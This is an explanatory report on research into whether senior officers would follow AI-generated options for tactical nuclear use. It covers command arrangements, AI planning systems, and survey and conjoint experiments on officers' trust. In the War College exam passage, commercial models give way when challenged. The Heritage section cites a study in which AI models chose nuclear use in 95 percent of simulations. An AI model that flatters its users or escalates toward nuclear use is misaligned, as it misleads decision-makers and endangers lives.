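# Survey experiments on whether senior officers would follow machine-generated options for using tactical nuclear weapons

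## Who prepares nuclear options, and what a survey experiment is

Military staffs use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft and compare plans, and some analysts want it to help assess nuclear strikes too. Researchers can test whether senior officers would act on AI advice by running a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign officers different versions of a questionnaire. Random assignment lets them attribute differences in the answers to differences between the versions. "Senior officer" here means roughly a lieutenant colonel or navy commander and above, which includes most students at the US war colleges. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use against military targets in a regional war, whereas strategic ones would strike an enemy's homeland from long range.

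The choice under study might face a colonel on the planning staff of a regional command, two weeks into a war with a nuclear-armed state. An enemy landing force is gathering at a port, and conventional strikes have not dispersed it. A planning program displays three courses of action, or "options", which are plans a staff offers its commander for reaching an objective. Two use conventional missiles. The other, which the program ranks first, uses one low-yield nuclear weapon against the port. The colonel has to tell the commander by evening which option the staff supports, and can reject the program's ranking.

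As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether senior officers would follow machine-generated options for using tactical nuclear weapons, so any answer has to come from studies that cover part of the question. Researchers have asked war college officers about military AI in general and tested whether cadets change an answer on an algorithm's advice. Others have included AI advice in a simulated nuclear crisis, or asked officers and officials about nuclear use without bringing up AI.

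### Officers recommend, the president decides

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this arrangement to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper reserving the decision for the president. The power rests largely on policy tradition, though its defenders often cite the president's constitutional role as Commander-in-Chief. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask military leaders for advice but doesn't need their agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but is not in the chain of command.

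Officers control much of the preparation. *JP 3-72* (2020), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on nuclear operations, describes a process that starts with guidance from the president, which the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn into more detailed policy. The commands then write plans, ideally before any crisis, so that planners have time to estimate whether a strike would work and what unintended harm it would do. Strategic Command, which runs the long-range missiles, missile submarines and bombers, does much of this work. The regional commands, which fight the war in their own part of the world, also take part. A regional commander may nominate targets for nuclear options that would help the campaign, and a discussion of nuclear use may begin at the bottom of the hierarchy as well as at the top.

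The staff then works through explosive yield, height of burst, fallout, delivery system and the law of armed conflict, with a military lawyer involved. A regional staff may lack the expertise for this, but Army specialist teams can help, and U.S. Air Force doctrine provides for liaison teams that work with the regional commander's staff on nuclear options. At the end of the process, the head of Strategic Command and the affected regional commander advise the president, who also hears from the secretary of defense, the chairman, other advisers and allies. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the 2025 nominee to lead Strategic Command listed factors in such a recommendation: the president's objectives, the posture of the forces, the consequences of using them and of holding back, and the likely effects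 on American and allied interests. Much of this requires prediction, the task for which advocates of nuclear AI want to use machines.

How much the staff's preferences matter depends on time. The Congressional Research Service reports that, by some analysts' estimates, the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning and decide if Russian missiles were on their way to the United States. The president would probably pick from a book of prepared plans, and would ask Strategic Command for an alternative only if time allowed. A nuclear war that grew out of a regional conflict might allow more time. Staffs could then draft new options for the situation, and a colonel could pass a view of them up the chain of command before anyone in Washington saw the options.

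For an officer, following a machine's nuclear option means choosing it, endorsing it or passing it up the chain of command because the machine recommended it. This falls well short of a launch, but it matters because presidents choose largely from what their staffs have prepared, and an option with a regional commander's support carries more weight than one the staff dropped. These arrangements are American. In NATO, the supreme commander in Europe advises the Nuclear Planning Group, and other nuclear states divide the work in their own ways, so a finding about US officers would not automatically apply elsewhere.

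### What AI contributes to military planning

Drafting courses of action is slow staff work, which makes it an obvious candidate for automation. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a system from the US Army's research laboratory that does this work with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A commander enters the mission as text or images, the system adds excerpts from military doctrine, and the model returns draft options within seconds. The commander can comment, get a revised version, and then approve or reject it. Because the commander makes the final choice, COA-GPT is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses information or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. Goecks tested it in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, against a human expert and against programs that learn by trial and error.

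COA-GPT was tested in a video game, which is very different from a war. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, treats it as an experimental system and worries about how a commander would use its numbers. Gallitelli points to the American body counts in Vietnam. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and even accurate figures would have been a poor measure of the enemy's will to keep fighting. Gallitelli proposes keeping AI as an aid to human judgment. An experiment is needed to find out whether officers would in fact treat it that way.

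By 2026 the practice had moved well past prototypes. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence about enemy troops in one picture of the battlefield. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that it also helps determine the best course of action for striking a target. The United States used it in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, credited advanced AI tools with cutting work that once took hours or even days to seconds, though he named no particular system.

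The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports on remarks that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made at an industry conference in March 2026. Stanley said Maven had identified the friendly unit best placed to hit a target and had generated courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions. So officers at war already receive machine-generated options, though these concerned how to hit a particular target, a narrower question than whether to use nuclear weapons. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths in Iran. The White House maintained that all the targets were legitimate.

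In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) tested whether a machine could also produce the broader reasoning behind a senior officer's recommendation. The Army War College prepares officers for the most senior posts, and its students sit an oral examination after their core courses. In February and March 2026, three faculty panels gave the same examination to four commercial models: ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. The examiners took two or three questions from the official list of 12, spoke with each model aloud, and asked unplanned follow-up questions. None of the models had the course readings.

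All four passed. On the college's scale, where 4.333 is an A+, Claude averaged 3.98 and the other three fell between 3.28 and 3.38, about a B+. Six of the eight examiners rated the machines' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students. The sample is small, and the examiners knew they were grading AI, which may have raised or lowered the marks. Still, an officer can no longer count on poor quality to reveal that an argument for a nuclear option was written by AI.

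When examiners challenged a model with follow-up questions, it gave way, a weakness that matters for nuclear advice. Told that its plan contained an error, Claude answered, "Of course. You're right." Boyce and colleagues conclude that such systems are not ready for roles in which leaders depend on them in high-stakes situations. The tendency to give way also complicates the idea of following a machine, because a colonel might easily get the program to drop the nuclear option or endorse it, depending on which the colonel prefers. A questionnaire with a fixed recommendation leaves out that exchange.

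### Nuclear planning moves more slowly

The Iran war is not evidence that AI already drafts nuclear options. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear integration of AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, where the effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The nuclear work they mention is cybersecurity for the command system. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists advising commanders on courses of action as a possible use, but adds that nobody outside governments knows how any particular country uses AI in nuclear command.

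Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, worries more about AI influencing nuclear plans indirectly. A language model might help an analyst frame a problem, or an image-recognition system might label a vehicle. The result goes into an assessment, which goes into a nuclear plan, and by then nobody remembers that a machine was involved. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear courses of action. Without disclosure, officers may follow a machine without knowing it, and an experiment that clearly labels its AI recommendations cannot test for this.

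Official policy is clearest about the last step, the decision to launch. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain has promised to maintain human political control of its weapons. Some commitments also cover the advice that precedes the decision. In a 2022 United Nations working paper, which Shanahan quotes, France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. US policy also promises to keep a human "in the loop" for such actions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

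None of this rules out the colonel's situation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that the scope of "the loop" is unclear. It certainly includes the launch decision but may not include recommendations about targets. The article imagines a fully automated chain that runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation on the leader's desk. A human would still decide, as the commitments require, but using only information the machine had supplied. Whether this formal requirement gives humans actual control depends on whether they weigh the advice they receive, which policy statements cannot establish.

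One proposal would bring AI advice close to the scene at the port. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published in August by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Peters (2026) imagines a president who has ordered a nuclear strike on Chinese forces after a Chinese nuclear attack and wants to avoid further escalation. The commander enters several strike options into a model of Chinese decision-making. The model calculates which option would most likely end the conflict and which carries the highest risk of a full nuclear response. The commander then treats the result as "a single input" in choosing what to do. Peters illustrates the possible output with invented figures for a conventional strike on a naval base on the island of Hainan: a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 percent for no response,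 10 percent for a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 percent for one on Hawaii.

Peters insists that humans must keep the authority to decide, and mentions a study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. The case for using AI anyway is that if it can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. Whether it can is hard to check. Paul Scharre argued in a January 2025 debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (*PONI Live Debate*, 2025) that no training data exist for a nuclear war, so a system might look reliable in peacetime and fail in a crisis. Sarah Mineiro, on the other side, argued that processing warning data faster would give the human more time to think. Both can be right, because sorting radar tracks and predicting Beijing's next move are different tasks, and the Heritage proposal concerns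 prediction, which is harder. It is also unclear whether officers would treat an AI prediction as only "a single input" if it came with a percentage. An experiment could measure how much weight they would give it.

### How a survey experiment isolates the effect of advice

If researchers asked officers whether they would accept nuclear advice from AI, any difference between those who use AI at work and those who do not would be hard to interpret, because the officers chose whether to use it. The War College examination contains a small example. The examiners who often used language models rated the machines as below average, while an occasional user was pleasantly surprised. Experience may have made the frequent users more critical, or they may have been critical to begin with or had different standards. With only eight examiners, who chose how often to use the models, it is impossible to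 tell which explanation is right.

Random assignment removes this problem. Suppose a computer randomly splits 200 officers into two groups of 100. Everyone reads the same vignette, a short written scenario such as the one about the port, with the same three options. The treatment group also reads that an AI planning system recommends the nuclear option, while the control group reads nothing more. The two groups will have roughly equal numbers of hawks and doves, pilots and submariners, and AI enthusiasts and sceptics, and will also be similar on traits that nobody thought to measure. If 30 control officers and 42 treated officers choose the nuclear option, the best estimate is that the extra line raised support by 12 percentage points. That difference is the advice effect, the change in how often officers choose an option when someone or something recommends it.

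The estimate has a margin of error because another round of coin tosses would have split the officers differently. For two groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100), or about 0.067. The usual 95 percent interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the estimate, from about 1 point below zero to 25 points above, so a study of 200 officers could not rule out that the recommendation had no effect. With 400 officers in each group, the margin would halve to between 6 and 7 points, and the interval around the same 12-point difference would exclude zero. A study's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 100 officers per group, the power to detect a true 12-point effect is only a little above 40 percent.

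Even a clear advice effect would not show whether it matters that the advice came from a machine, because officers might respond the same way to any recommendation. Researchers therefore need another group that reads the same recommendation attributed to the human planning staff. If 48 of 100 officers in this group choose the nuclear option, compared with 42 of 100 in the machine-advice group, the source effect (the difference between machine and human advice) is minus 6 percentage points. In this invented case, officers give the machine's advice less weight than the staff's, but the machine's advice still moves 12 in every 100 of them towards nuclear use. Officers would look resistant to AI if a report mentioned only the source effect, and easily swayed if it mentioned only the advice effect. Larger designs can vary many features of a scenario at once, but they rely on the same comparison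 between groups that differ only by chance.

Following a program's advice also differs from trusting the program, which means believing that it will reliably perform as expected. An officer may think the program is accurate but refuse the nuclear option on moral grounds. Another may distrust the program but endorse the option because he or she already preferred it. The control group accounts for officers like the second, who would have made the same choice without advice, which a question about trust cannot do.

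The terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" also appear throughout this literature, and writers often use them loosely. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Scharre's example in the 2025 debate was the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while its operators were nominally in control of automation they did not understand. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the facts are unclear. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's output even though it is known to be at least as good as the alternative.

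Both definitions depend on a standard of accuracy, and nuclear options have hardly any, because there is no record of limited nuclear strikes against which to score a program's recommendations. If 42 officers in 100 follow the machine, researchers cannot tell from that number alone whether the officers relied on it too much or too little. They can get around this by giving respondents an accuracy figure for the fictional system and seeing whether their choices respond to it. They can also plant an error in the recommendation, such as a strike that would send fallout over friendly troops in the forecast wind, and count how many officers endorse the option anyway. The second method comes closer to testing for the danger that worries the critics, because it catches officers passing along a mistake they could have noticed.

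## War college officers on approving and trusting military AI

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, ran an experiment on what officers think of AI in war. The officers were students at the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. *AI and the future of warfare* (Lushenko 2023), published that November in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports as its main finding that officers can support a military technology they don't trust. If the same is true of planning software, asking officers how much they trust AI may be a poor way to predict whether they would act on its advice.

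### Four kinds of AI-enabled warfare

Lushenko created four scenarios by varying whether a hypothetical AI technology was used for tactical or strategic decisions and whether humans or the machine had oversight. Tactical decisions concern the fighting itself, such as which target to hit, while strategic decisions concern the aims of the war and the means of reaching them.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
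|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur warfare: people control machines in battle, for example to destroy an enemy arms cache | Minotaur warfare: machines direct people in battle, from foot patrols to formations of fighter jets |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic warfare: algorithms forecast enemy moves and compare strategies, while people stay in charge | Singleton warfare, or the "AI general": a machine has wide latitude to steer the war |

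The mythical creatures make it easier to remember which tactical type is which. A centaur has a human head on a horse's body, and a minotaur has a bull's head on a man's.

Lushenko randomly assigned each officer one scenario to read. A fifth group, the baseline, read a version that specified neither feature. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one (low) to five (high). Lushenko defines trust as an expectation that the technology will perform reliably towards goals the user shares, and support as approval of its adoption.

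The colonel's situation at the port is closest to mosaic warfare, because the program ranks courses of action for a commander and people remain in charge. Although the weapon is called tactical, using it could change the whole war, so it would count as a strategic decision in Lushenko's scheme.

All five groups read about AI and none read about a human staff doing the same work, so the experiment cannot show whether officers judge that work differently when it comes from AI. The officers also received no recommendation to accept or reject. The percentages below compare officers who read about a particular kind of AI with officers who read about AI in general.

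The respondents were a convenience sample of officers Lushenko could reach, not a random draw from the armed forces. Most were field-grade officers, from majors and navy lieutenant commanders up to colonels and navy captains, so some ranked just below the senior officers who matter most for nuclear planning. They knew targeting well, and many had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones. Lushenko calls the sample a hard test because such experience may make officers more distrustful of AI than their juniors. That reasoning supports a finding that officers trust AI, but it also means that distrust would be easier to find in this sample.

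### Where support and trust come apart

The officers generally distrusted the technologies, and they trusted the AI general least. Compared with the baseline, trust fell by 18.8 percent for singleton warfare and by 10.5 percent for mosaic warfare. If the baseline average were 3 on the five-point scale, for example, trust would have fallen to about 2.4 and 2.7. Human oversight seems to have reduced the distrust of AI in strategic decisions but not removed it. Support for singleton warfare fell by 18.3 percent, nearly as much as trust, so on this evidence alone the two questions might have been measuring a single attitude.

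Officers supported minotaur warfare, which puts a machine in charge of people on the battlefield, more than any of the other three kinds, with a change of around 6.5 percent from the baseline. Their support for it was significantly higher than their trust in it, which Lushenko and other scholars call a "trust paradox". Their support is also odd because they preferred to keep a human in control of strategic decisions.

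Lushenko attributes officers' support for AI they don't trust to its speed. Senior military leaders believe that the way to beat a near-equal enemy is to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, and a machine that directs the fighting could do that. Officers may therefore feel obliged to embrace a form of warfare that goes against their own preferences. In a 2024 Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because the military leadership presents AI as game-changing.

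This may well be true, but the experiment did not test it, because Lushenko randomised the technology and did not vary the leadership's message. A researcher could test it by telling half the officers that the head of their service had endorsed the system and checking whether support rose while trust stayed the same. Officers could also support a system they doubt without pressure from leaders, because an unreliable tool looks better than none when the enemy has one.

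The survey has some non-experimental evidence on that motive. Officers who thought that other countries' adoption of AI compels the United States to adopt it too tended to trust the technologies more. This fits the paradox rather badly, because if fear of falling behind made officers back systems they distrusted, it should raise support without changing trust. Perhaps officers who want the technology persuade themselves that it works. More educated officers trusted it less, and those who saw a moral obligation to use it abroad reported both more trust and more support. The survey did not randomly assign these beliefs or education levels, so other differences between officers could explain any of these patterns.

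The paradox is a difference between averages, so it also shouldn't be read as a description of the typical officer. Suppose average support for a system is half a point higher than average trust. Half the officers might have rated support one point above trust, while the rest rated them equally. Or one officer in eight might have given a 1 for trust and a 5 for support, while the rest rated them equally. In the second case, a few officers would field a system they consider useless, but in the first there may be no such officers. Some of the gap may also come from the questions, because a 3 for "support" may not be as favorable as a 3 for "trust", or may be more so. The share of officers who score low on trust and high on support would be more useful for predicting conduct than the two averages.

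The article does not give the number of respondents, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. Detecting a difference between two groups' averages with 80 percent power takes roughly 16 × (s/d)² people per group, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the true difference. If the baseline average is 3 and the standard deviation is one point, an 18.8 percent decline is 0.56 points and takes about 50 officers per group to detect. A 10.5 percent decline takes about 160 per group, and a 6.5 percent change takes about 420. Comparing support with trust takes fewer officers because each officer answered both questions.

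The result for mosaic warfare also looks fragile because it depends on the choice of test. Average trust fell by a statistically significant amount, but when Lushenko estimated the change in the probability of trusting the technology, only singleton warfare showed a significant effect. The mosaic result is therefore weak evidence of how officers regard AI advice on strategy. The evidence that officers have less trust in an AI general is stronger, though hardly anyone proposes giving a machine that role in nuclear planning.

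### Lushenko's nuclear question

None of the article's scenarios featured nuclear weapons, but Lushenko asks whether officers who support machine control on the battlefield without trusting it might also support handing some nuclear decisions to tactical-level AI. He cites wargames at the Naval War College and elsewhere, which suggest that cyber capabilities can encourage automation in nuclear command, as well as pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise lower-level commanders in advance to use the weapons.

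Lushenko concedes that the idea may seem outlandish. It conflicts with the president's sole authority to order nuclear use and with research on the nuclear "taboo", the strong norm against using these weapons. But Russia's threats in Ukraine have led the US military to reconsider limited nuclear use, and the war colleges are again teaching officers how to keep operating during a tactical nuclear exchange. The officers in such surveys are therefore among those the military is preparing for a war like the one at the port.

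The survey gives little reason to think officers would follow a machine's advice to use tactical nuclear weapons. Officers backed machine control of combat in general, where a mistake might destroy the wrong arms cache or lose a patrol. They trusted it least for decisions that shape a whole war, and supported it less there too. If a nuclear strike counts as that kind of decision, as it does under American rules, the survey suggests they would resist. But officers who see a low-yield weapon as a larger artillery shell might accept machine control of it, as they do for combat in general. Lushenko says the matter needs far more testing. A first step would be to find out which view of these weapons officers hold.

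### Cadets and the next generation of officers

Scholars often assume that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars because they grew up with digital technology. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, examined this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (*Armed Forces & Society*, 2024). Cadets are students training to become officers. The study classifies warfare in the same way, by level of decision and type of oversight.

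On the podcast, Lushenko said that the war college officers already support minotaur warfare, in which machines direct troops, more than they trust it. Cadets, he said, "can be trained to trust and support" it about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. The cadets were therefore warier of machines that direct troops than of machines that help with strategy, and did not yet share the officers' enthusiasm for minotaur warfare. Lushenko concluded that cadets could be "digital immigrants" as much as "digital natives", people at home with the technology from childhood.

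The difference between cadets and lieutenant colonels fits the idea that officers learn to support such systems during their careers, but does not prove it. The two groups also differ in age, education, combat experience and closeness to the people who write doctrine, and any of these could explain the gap. Researchers would need to train some cadets and not others to answer the separate question of what training can do.

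Sparrow warned against deferring to the young. People who grow up with a technology may come to understand that the old fears were silly, or the fears may have been right and people stop noticing the harm because the technology is everywhere. Either could explain why trust rises from one generation to the next. This matters for nuclear planning because a cadet who answered a survey in the early 2020s might be a lieutenant colonel on a regional staff by about 2040.

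Lushenko also described a classroom exercise at the Army War College that came closer to actual planning. One group of students worked through a military planning process without AI. Another used AI to check for anything it had missed, and a third used it from the start to draw up a policy. After pooling the students' feedback, the instructors stressed the experience and expertise that let an officer recognise a bad answer. Lushenko wants officers at every rank to learn to plan without AI before they plan with it. The exercise was designed for teaching and was not a controlled trial, but instructors could turn it into one by assigning students to the three groups at random and comparing their plans.

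### British and Finnish officers

Evidence from other countries is thinner than citations make it look. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) suggests that the American findings may extend to allies, citing a study of senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. On Lushenko's account, those officers weigh much the same factors as Americans when they consider AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions.

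In *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) asked serving military personnel about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's physical or psychological performance beyond its normal limits. They ran nine focus groups and a web survey in which 43 participants rated how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were, including necessity, informed consent, privacy, and transparency and accountability. Some of these principles might also matter to officers who use AI, but the study did not ask anyone to judge a machine's recommendation or compare randomly assigned groups. It therefore doesn't show how British officers would respond to machine-generated options.

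The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) examines AI in British battlefield command, drawing on a literature review and interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. The researchers expect AI to change command posts and even military identity, though not in a linear way. Such interviews help in writing realistic survey vignettes, but they cannot measure how often officers would accept a program's advice.

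*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, 2026) reports a survey, again not an experiment, of students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. Of the officers invited, 134 (69 percent) responded. Most officers at that level have served for ten to fifteen years. Respondents rated six statements from "fully disagree" to "fully agree" and could explain each answer, which about 68 percent did.

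Two of the statements bear more directly on whether officers would follow AI than a general question about trust does. One was that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited operations, "including giving orders to soldiers". Many officers replied that decisions about human life and lethal force must stay with people, who carry the legal responsibility. Others saw room for exceptions, and some argued that a machine could order an action as well as a human could when there is practically no alternative. Another suggestion was to let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people.

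The other statement was "I could directly rely on the common operational picture generated by an AI system". A common operational picture is a shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. Many officers would rely on one if the system had proved reliable in tests and in practice and they understood how it worked. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single human, while others said "not yet" or wanted a person to interpret the result. This reliance could matter at the port even if the colonel distrusts the program's ranking, because if the picture wrongly shows the landing force still gathered there, a human planner using it might recommend the nuclear option without a machine suggesting it.

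Opinion changed between the two rounds. When asked in autumn 2025 whether AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring, most respondents said it should be used as widely as possible and argued that limits would only give an adversary the advantage. The change may partly reflect the fact that each round surveyed different students, but progress in AI and the war in Ukraine are also obvious possible causes.

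Turunen and Keinonen also told respondents to assume that no law stood in the way and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. This helped isolate the officers' own views, but it removed two objections that would weigh heavily in a nuclear decision. Finland has no nuclear weapons, and the survey did not ask about advice on using them. Its strongest lesson for a nuclear study is that officers attach conditions to their answers, so their agreement to rely on a tested and understood system does not extend to whatever system is in use during a crisis.

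### Why neither answer measures following

Support for a system and trust in it are attitudes toward the system as a whole, and they don't determine whether an officer will follow a particular recommendation. The colonel at the port might consider the planning program unreliable and still send its first choice up the chain of command, because the commander has ordered the staff to use the program or because evening is close and nobody has prepared an alternative. A colleague who trusts the program might still reject the nuclear option. If the objection were legal or moral, better forecasts would not change that officer's mind.

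Definitions in the literature blur the line between trusting AI and using it. In 2023 Lushenko treated trust as a belief about performance, but Lushenko's 2026 article defines it as the decision to use a technology because of such a belief. The later definition makes it hard to classify an officer who uses a distrusted system under orders. The article also gives reasons to keep belief and conduct separate. People sometimes trust AI "by proxy", after watching others work with it, and subordinates may adopt it because their leaders expect them to. Others are so sceptical that they keep overriding the machine and lose its benefits. Fear of blame could also discourage leaders from following a machine's advice, since they might face censure or removal if they did so and lost a war.

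A trust survey could mislead readers about how many officers would follow a planning program's advice. In a hypothetical group of 100 officers, 30 trust the program and 70 do not. Its recommendation raises support for the nuclear option by 20 percentage points among those who trust it and by 10 points among those who don't. Trust doubles the effect of the advice, yet the program persuades six of the trusting officers and seven of the distrustful ones, so most of the officers it persuades say they don't trust it. Reporting that 70 percent of officers distrust the program would be accurate but would falsely reassure anyone worried about automation bias.

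Researchers could test whether anything like this happens by measuring officers' trust in the program before showing them its recommendation, then comparing the advice's effect on trusting and distrustful officers. If they asked about trust afterwards, officers appalled by a nuclear recommendation might rate the program as less trustworthy for having made it, and low trust would then be a result of rejecting the option rather than a cause.

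Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente who joined the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, proposed treating trust as an unquestioning attitude. This shifts the focus from what officers say about a system to whether they check its work. Two officers might both rate the planning program 4 out of 5, but only one might check the fallout forecast before endorsing the strike. Henschke also distinguished trusting a system from whether it deserves trust. An officer who follows good advice without checking it has been lucky, because he or she would also have passed a bad recommendation on to the commander.

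None of the surveys of serving officers described here recorded whether officers followed a machine's advice. In October 2023, Lushenko ran another experiment at the same two colleges, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. The experiment varied nine attributes of an AI technology but again asked officers about their trust in working with it. To observe whether people follow advice, researchers have to give them some along with a decision, then record what they choose. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did this with cadets at West Point.

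## How features of an AI system change officers' trust

An officer who distrusts "AI" may be thinking of a system that picks its own targets, or of one that makes too many mistakes. Lushenko's second experiment at the two war colleges could separate such concerns because it was a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at once and estimates the effect of each. Lushenko used it to learn what makes officers trust a military technology.

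### Nine features in nine scenarios

Every scenario began with a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of roughly equal strength. The officer then read how the forces used the technology and what happened as a result. For each scenario, a computer randomly chose the details of nine features. One scenario might describe a ground system that carries out strikes with maximum precision and no human control, kills no more than two civilians, saves about 200 American soldiers, contributes a great deal to the mission, falls under no regulation and is also used in China.

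Each officer rated their trust in the technology in nine scenarios, from one (strong distrust) to five (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. In a January 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reported nearly 100 high-quality responses and more than 800 ratings, which is consistent with a sample of 90 to 100 officers. Most of the thousands of possible combinations of features never came up. But when a feature had three versions, each version appeared in roughly 270 ratings or more, enough to compare average trust between versions.

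Researchers usually report the results of a conjoint experiment as average marginal component effects. This is the mean change in the answer when one feature switches from one version to another, averaged over all the other features. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives a formal definition, which it credits to Hainmueller and colleagues. In simplified notation:

AMCE = E[Ȳ(new, rest) − Ȳ(old, rest)]

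Here Ȳ is the average answer officers would give to a scenario, "new" and "old" are the two versions of the feature under study, and "rest" stands for the other eight features. E averages over the combinations of those eight. Because the computer chose each feature independently, the researcher can estimate the effect by taking the average rating of all scenarios with the new version and subtracting the average rating of all scenarios with the old one.

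The average effect therefore depends on which scenarios the survey includes, even if officers' views stay the same. Suppose full autonomy lowers trust by 0.15 in a system that carries out strikes and by 0.03 in one that collects intelligence. If half the scenarios involve strikes and half involve intelligence collection, the average effect is −0.09. If all of them involve strikes, it is −0.15.

An effect of 0.11 means that the officers' average trust rating rose by 0.11 on the 0 to 1 scale, not that 11 more officers in every 100 came to trust the AI. Lushenko describes the effect as a change in the probability that officers trust the AI, but the officers gave ratings.

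### What raised and lowered trust

| Feature | Change in the scenario | Effect on trust (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | From control shared with humans to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Purpose | From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
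| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.05 |
| Platform | Between ground, air and space | None detected |
| Other adopters | Between rivals, allies and partners of the United States | None detected |

The ninth feature was the number of friendly soldiers saved. Saving more soldiers raised trust, but civilian deaths mattered more to the officers. Going from almost no civilian deaths to the highest number, which one officer put at 1,000 to 2,000 in a comment, lowered trust by about one and a quarter steps on the five-point scale, from an average rating of roughly 4.1 to roughly 2.9. Maximum precision raised trust by a little under half a step.

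The officers' trust averaged about 0.65 across all scenarios, or 3.6 on the original scale, which is above neutral. Lushenko stresses their scepticism, and their written comments support that. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but conceded that AI is a big part of the future. Still, when rating a specified system, the officers trusted it moderately and adjusted their trust to what they learned about it.

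The large effect of civilian deaths makes it unclear what the officers were rating. Lushenko separates trust in a technology's performance from judgments about legitimacy or rightful conduct, but a system can kill 1,000 civilians while doing exactly what its designers and users expected. Officers may have assumed that so many deaths meant the system had malfunctioned, in which case they were rating performance. Or they may have used the trust question to express disapproval of the result. The two readings lead to different predictions for nuclear options, because a nuclear strike could kill many civilians even if the planning software worked perfectly. If deaths lower trust only as a sign of malfunction, a correct forecast of heavy casualties need not make officers trust the software less.

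Some officers evidently weighed lives against each other. One distrusted any system that might kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save 0 to 2 soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many Americans. Separate average effects for civilians and soldiers cannot capture this rule, because it depends on the ratio of civilians killed to soldiers saved. Lushenko therefore also looked at features in combination. Officers trusted the AI less if it killed more than 20 to 22 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission.

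Officers' average trust was higher when humans and the machine shared control (0.68) than when the machine was fully autonomous (0.59) or when humans operated the system manually. In a system that carries out strikes, the effect of full autonomy was −0.12, about half a step. This appears to be the whole effect of full autonomy in strike scenarios, rather than an addition to the overall effect of −0.09. If so, the two figures are close, and this is only weak evidence that officers mind autonomy more in strikes than in other uses. One officer wanted better than 95 percent accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable.

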